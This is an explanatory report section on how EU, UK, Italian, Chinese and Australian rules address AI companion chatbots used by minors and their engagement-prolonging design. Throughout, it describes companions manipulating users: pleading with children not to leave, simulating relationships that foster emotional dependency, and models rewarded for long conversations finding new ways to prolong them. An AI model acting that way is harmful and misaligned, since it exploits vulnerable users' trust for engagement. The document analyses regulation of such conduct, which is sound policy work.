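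### Consumer law without the harm threshold

EU consumer law may offer an easier case because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. It bans practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' economic decisions. When a practice affects a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age or credulity, and the company could have foreseen this, courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. For My AI, which is open to users aged 13 and over, that could mean an average young teenager.

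A lawyer would first have to show that staying in a chat is an economic decision. Continuing to use a service can be one, according to the European Commission's 2021 guidance, which is not binding. This makes sense when the company sells advertisements or subscriptions.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC see other weaknesses in the directive. Its usual standard is a reasonably informed consumer who chooses rationally, which ignores how much more the company knows about the user than the user knows about the company. The directive also works best against marketing claims and deals poorly with the design of the app. The two groups argue that describing a chatbot as having a mind or being able to understand may be a misleading practice, and so may having a character pose as a psychologist.

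The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, separately bans manipulative interfaces. The ban covers platforms that share users' content with the public, so it applies to Snapchat but probably not to a private conversation on Replika. According to European Parliament (2026), the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under this law cover certain AI features, along with practices that can lead to addictive behaviour.

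### Two proposals on addictive design

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, eight weeks after it proposed the EU KIDS Act. Neither is law yet. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the two proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive on unfair practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would let the Commission pursue EU-wide infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities now do most of this enforcement. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

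Article 10 would ban any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not it belongs to a platform, so it would cover Replika. It is less clear whether a chatbot's messages are part of the "interface", and companies would presumably argue that they aren't.

The draft also settles whether staying in a chat is a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, report that continuing to use a service would count as one. They add that vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair a person's judgment, so ordinary loneliness might not qualify, though a recent bereavement might.

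According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the main remedy for addictive features is an off switch. A Chinese news report on a leaked draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), says that the rules would cover AI systems that prolong interaction by simulating a relationship. That provision, if it survives, describes Mira's plea almost exactly. The proposal would also require companies to disable in-app currency by default for minors in products that they aim at minors or know minors use, though a parent could turn it on. Linky's card draws would be an obvious target, though a company might argue that currency a child earns by logging in falls outside a rule about spending.

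Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects on behalf of the civil liberties network EDRi that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. This is a serious problem for companions, because a girl who believes that her companion Mira needs her is unlikely to look for a setting that makes Mira act less needy. California's limits, by contrast, apply unless a parent changes them.

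The technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category. It argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the features cause addiction and confuses addiction with attention and engagement. It adds that books and television might also be addictive by the Commission's definition. ITIF is right that heavy use isn't a diagnosis, and the evidence on companions doesn't establish addiction in minors either. But a legislator doesn't need a diagnosis to decide that an app should let a child leave when she says goodnight. The objection is stronger against a broad ban on whatever leads to "excessive" use, because such a ban requires defining how much use is excessive.

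Both sides have lobbied on the law. In February, Corporate Europe Observatory (2026), a campaign group, accused large technology companies of trying to weaken or stop the law.

### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The EU KIDS Act addresses companions more directly. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would cover both companions and general chatbots if minors can access them. Companies would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small, monitor them afterwards.

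The proposal would also stop Mira from using what a minor told her in an earlier conversation, except where safety requires it. She could follow up on suicidal thoughts a child mentioned the night before, but not on a maths test the child mentioned. Social networks could no longer switch on a chatbot automatically for minors or display it prominently to them, so Snapchat would presumably have to stop pinning My AI to the top of their chat lists.

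Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. It also quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The act's text is less strict than her statement. Roeingh reads it as allowing companionship and emotional engagement and banning only designs through which attachment is likely to become dependency.

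Nobody knows exactly where that happens. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but together they may lead her to rely on the companion instead of on people. A rule that covers the whole relationship can address this pattern, which a list of forbidden sentences might miss. Such a rule also requires a company to predict, before release, how a companion will affect children as different as a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old over months. The longest trials of companions lasted a few weeks and were conducted with adults.

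Another gap, according to Roeingh, is that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training. A company that rewards its model for long conversations could formally comply by instructing the model not to plead, while training keeps producing new ways to prolong conversations. Requiring companies to disclose what they reward their models for would be a simple improvement.

The proposal sets a minimum age for social media but treats chatbots differently. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks whether this difference fits how children use chatbots. A June 2026 survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds found that 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI confided in it. While 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI every week, 26% of parents thought their child of that age did. A system that depends on parents noticing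 a problem would miss many of these children.

Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre think tank, argued in April that existing EU law was insufficient for AI companions and that the Digital Fairness Act should fill the gap. The Commission has since split the task between two proposals. If both pass, a companion's plea to a 13-year-old could fall under the AI Act, the KIDS Act and consumer law at once, each with different tests.

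### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against an AI companion before any of these proposals existed. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, this was because Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and did too little to verify ages. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

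None of those grounds required proof that Replika had manipulated anyone or kept a child online. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so Luka had to explain its legal basis for processing data, and the authority didn't have to measure harm. That makes data protection law a practical tool against companion companies, but an imprecise one, because a company could write a better privacy policy and check ages properly without removing any of its chatbot's pleas for users to stay.

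The GDPR could go somewhat further. If a company relies on consent to process personal data, a parent has to give it for children under 16, though each country may lower that age to as little as 13. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also doubt that a distressed user can consent freely under the influence of manipulative design. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in a court case about an AI companion. In Italy, a 2025 law requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use AI systems.

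### Britain's children's code and Online Safety Act

The children's code, from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under one of its 15 standards, companies should not use nudge techniques (designs that steer people toward a choice) to get children to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. The 2019 draft would also have barred nudging children to keep using a service for longer, but the ICO dropped those words from the standard.

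The code still addresses engagement in its section on detrimental uses of data, where the ICO advises against using a child's personal data to keep her on a service and recommends features such as pause buttons. This advice would cover a companion's plea that draws on what a girl confided last week, but probably not a generic "Leaving already?", which uses hardly any personal data. The code isn't a separate law, and the ICO can't fine companies for breaking it, but the ICO takes it into account when enforcing data protection law.

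The ICO has applied that law to a companion once. In 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, including risks to users aged 13 to 17. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty. The ICO did not decide whether an app may try to keep a child talking.

Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers user-shared content and search. Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act applies to a chatbot if people can share its output or their own characters with other users, or if it searches the web. The Act therefore covers at least part of Character.AI, but excludes many private conversations with companions that lack these features. Covered services must assess risks to children, taking into account features that affect how much children use the service. But the resulting duties concern harmful content, such as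 the promotion of suicide, so long use matters only if it exposes a child to more of that content.

In June 2026 the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and a ban on social media for under-16s. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) argues that the companion ban misjudges the danger, because teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a partner. The criticism is fair about attachment, since Mira could still say "I need you!" as a best friend. But a ban on romance would stop some of the worst conversations that auditors found.

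### China's duty to let users leave

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. A final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026 and may differ in detail from the draft described here.

The draft covers services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Companies may not design them to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. They must watch for signs of extreme emotion and dependence and intervene when they find them. After two hours of continuous use, the service must suggest a break. Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. They also get a special mode that lets guardians see a summary of use, block characters and limit time.

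Under the draft, a companion must also offer a convenient way to exit, may not obstruct a user who wants to leave, and must stop when the user asks, whether with a button or in words. These rules would cover curiosity hooks as well as pleas to stay, because no one would have to decide whether "one more thing" is an emotional appeal. They could also affect MiniMax, which runs Xingye in China and trains its model to skip ahead in the story after characters part. If a user's "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, the model could not start the next scene until the user returned.

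The duty to detect dependence is much harder to carry out. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which even the best safety filter missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and chatbots. Dependence develops over weeks, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time will probably do worse. Unlike the exit rule, the duty also requires a company to profile users by constantly monitoring their emotions. The company could use the same profile to detect a child's growing dependence and to keep the child using the companion.

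### Australia's codes

In Australia, industry bodies draft online safety codes, which become enforceable once the regulator, eSafety, registers them. Codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Services must keep minors away from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They must check ages more strictly if their chatbot is more likely to produce such material. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

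These codes would have applied to many of the replies that adults posing as children received on Character.AI. They don't cover an affectionate, non-sexual character that begs a child to stay. The notices eSafety sent to four companion companies in 2025 were not findings that any of them had broken a rule.

### What sets off each duty

| Rule | Trigger | Who must show what | Use against engagement design |
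|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Effect on behaviour and likely harm | Authority proves every element | No known fine |
| EU consumer law | Effect on an economic decision | Authority or claimant proves distortion | No known companion case about pleas |
| EU KIDS Act | Minors' access and a likely effect, dependency | Company assesses risk before release | Proposal only |
| Digital Fairness Act | Features and their likely effect | Authority proves a breach | Proposal only |
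| GDPR in Italy | Use of personal data | Company demonstrates compliance | Fine for Replika, on other grounds |
| UK children's code | Likely use by children, and use of their data | Company assesses and justifies the risk | My AI case closed without penalty |
| UK Online Safety Act | Type of service and risk of harmful content | Company assesses the risk | Only indirectly relevant |
| China's draft | Human-like service, with extra duties for minors | Company detects dependence and lets users leave | No known penalty |
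| Australia's codes | Risk of harmful material and the user's age | Company applies safeguards | Doesn't cover it directly |

A rule based on a design's effect can cover tricks nobody has thought of yet, which New York's list can't. But someone has to prove the effect, and the research needed to prove it in minors doesn't exist. A duty to assess risk makes the company, which has the data, examine the risk first. The weakness of this approach is that the company also writes the assessment, and the My AI case ended once that assessment was good enough.

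China's exit rule is closer to New York's approach because an investigator only has to check what the app did, for example by repeating the audit of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues. No European proposal has a test this simple, although Article 14 of the KIDS Act could allow one if the Commission wrote guidelines treating resistance to a child's goodbye as a feature likely to create dependency.
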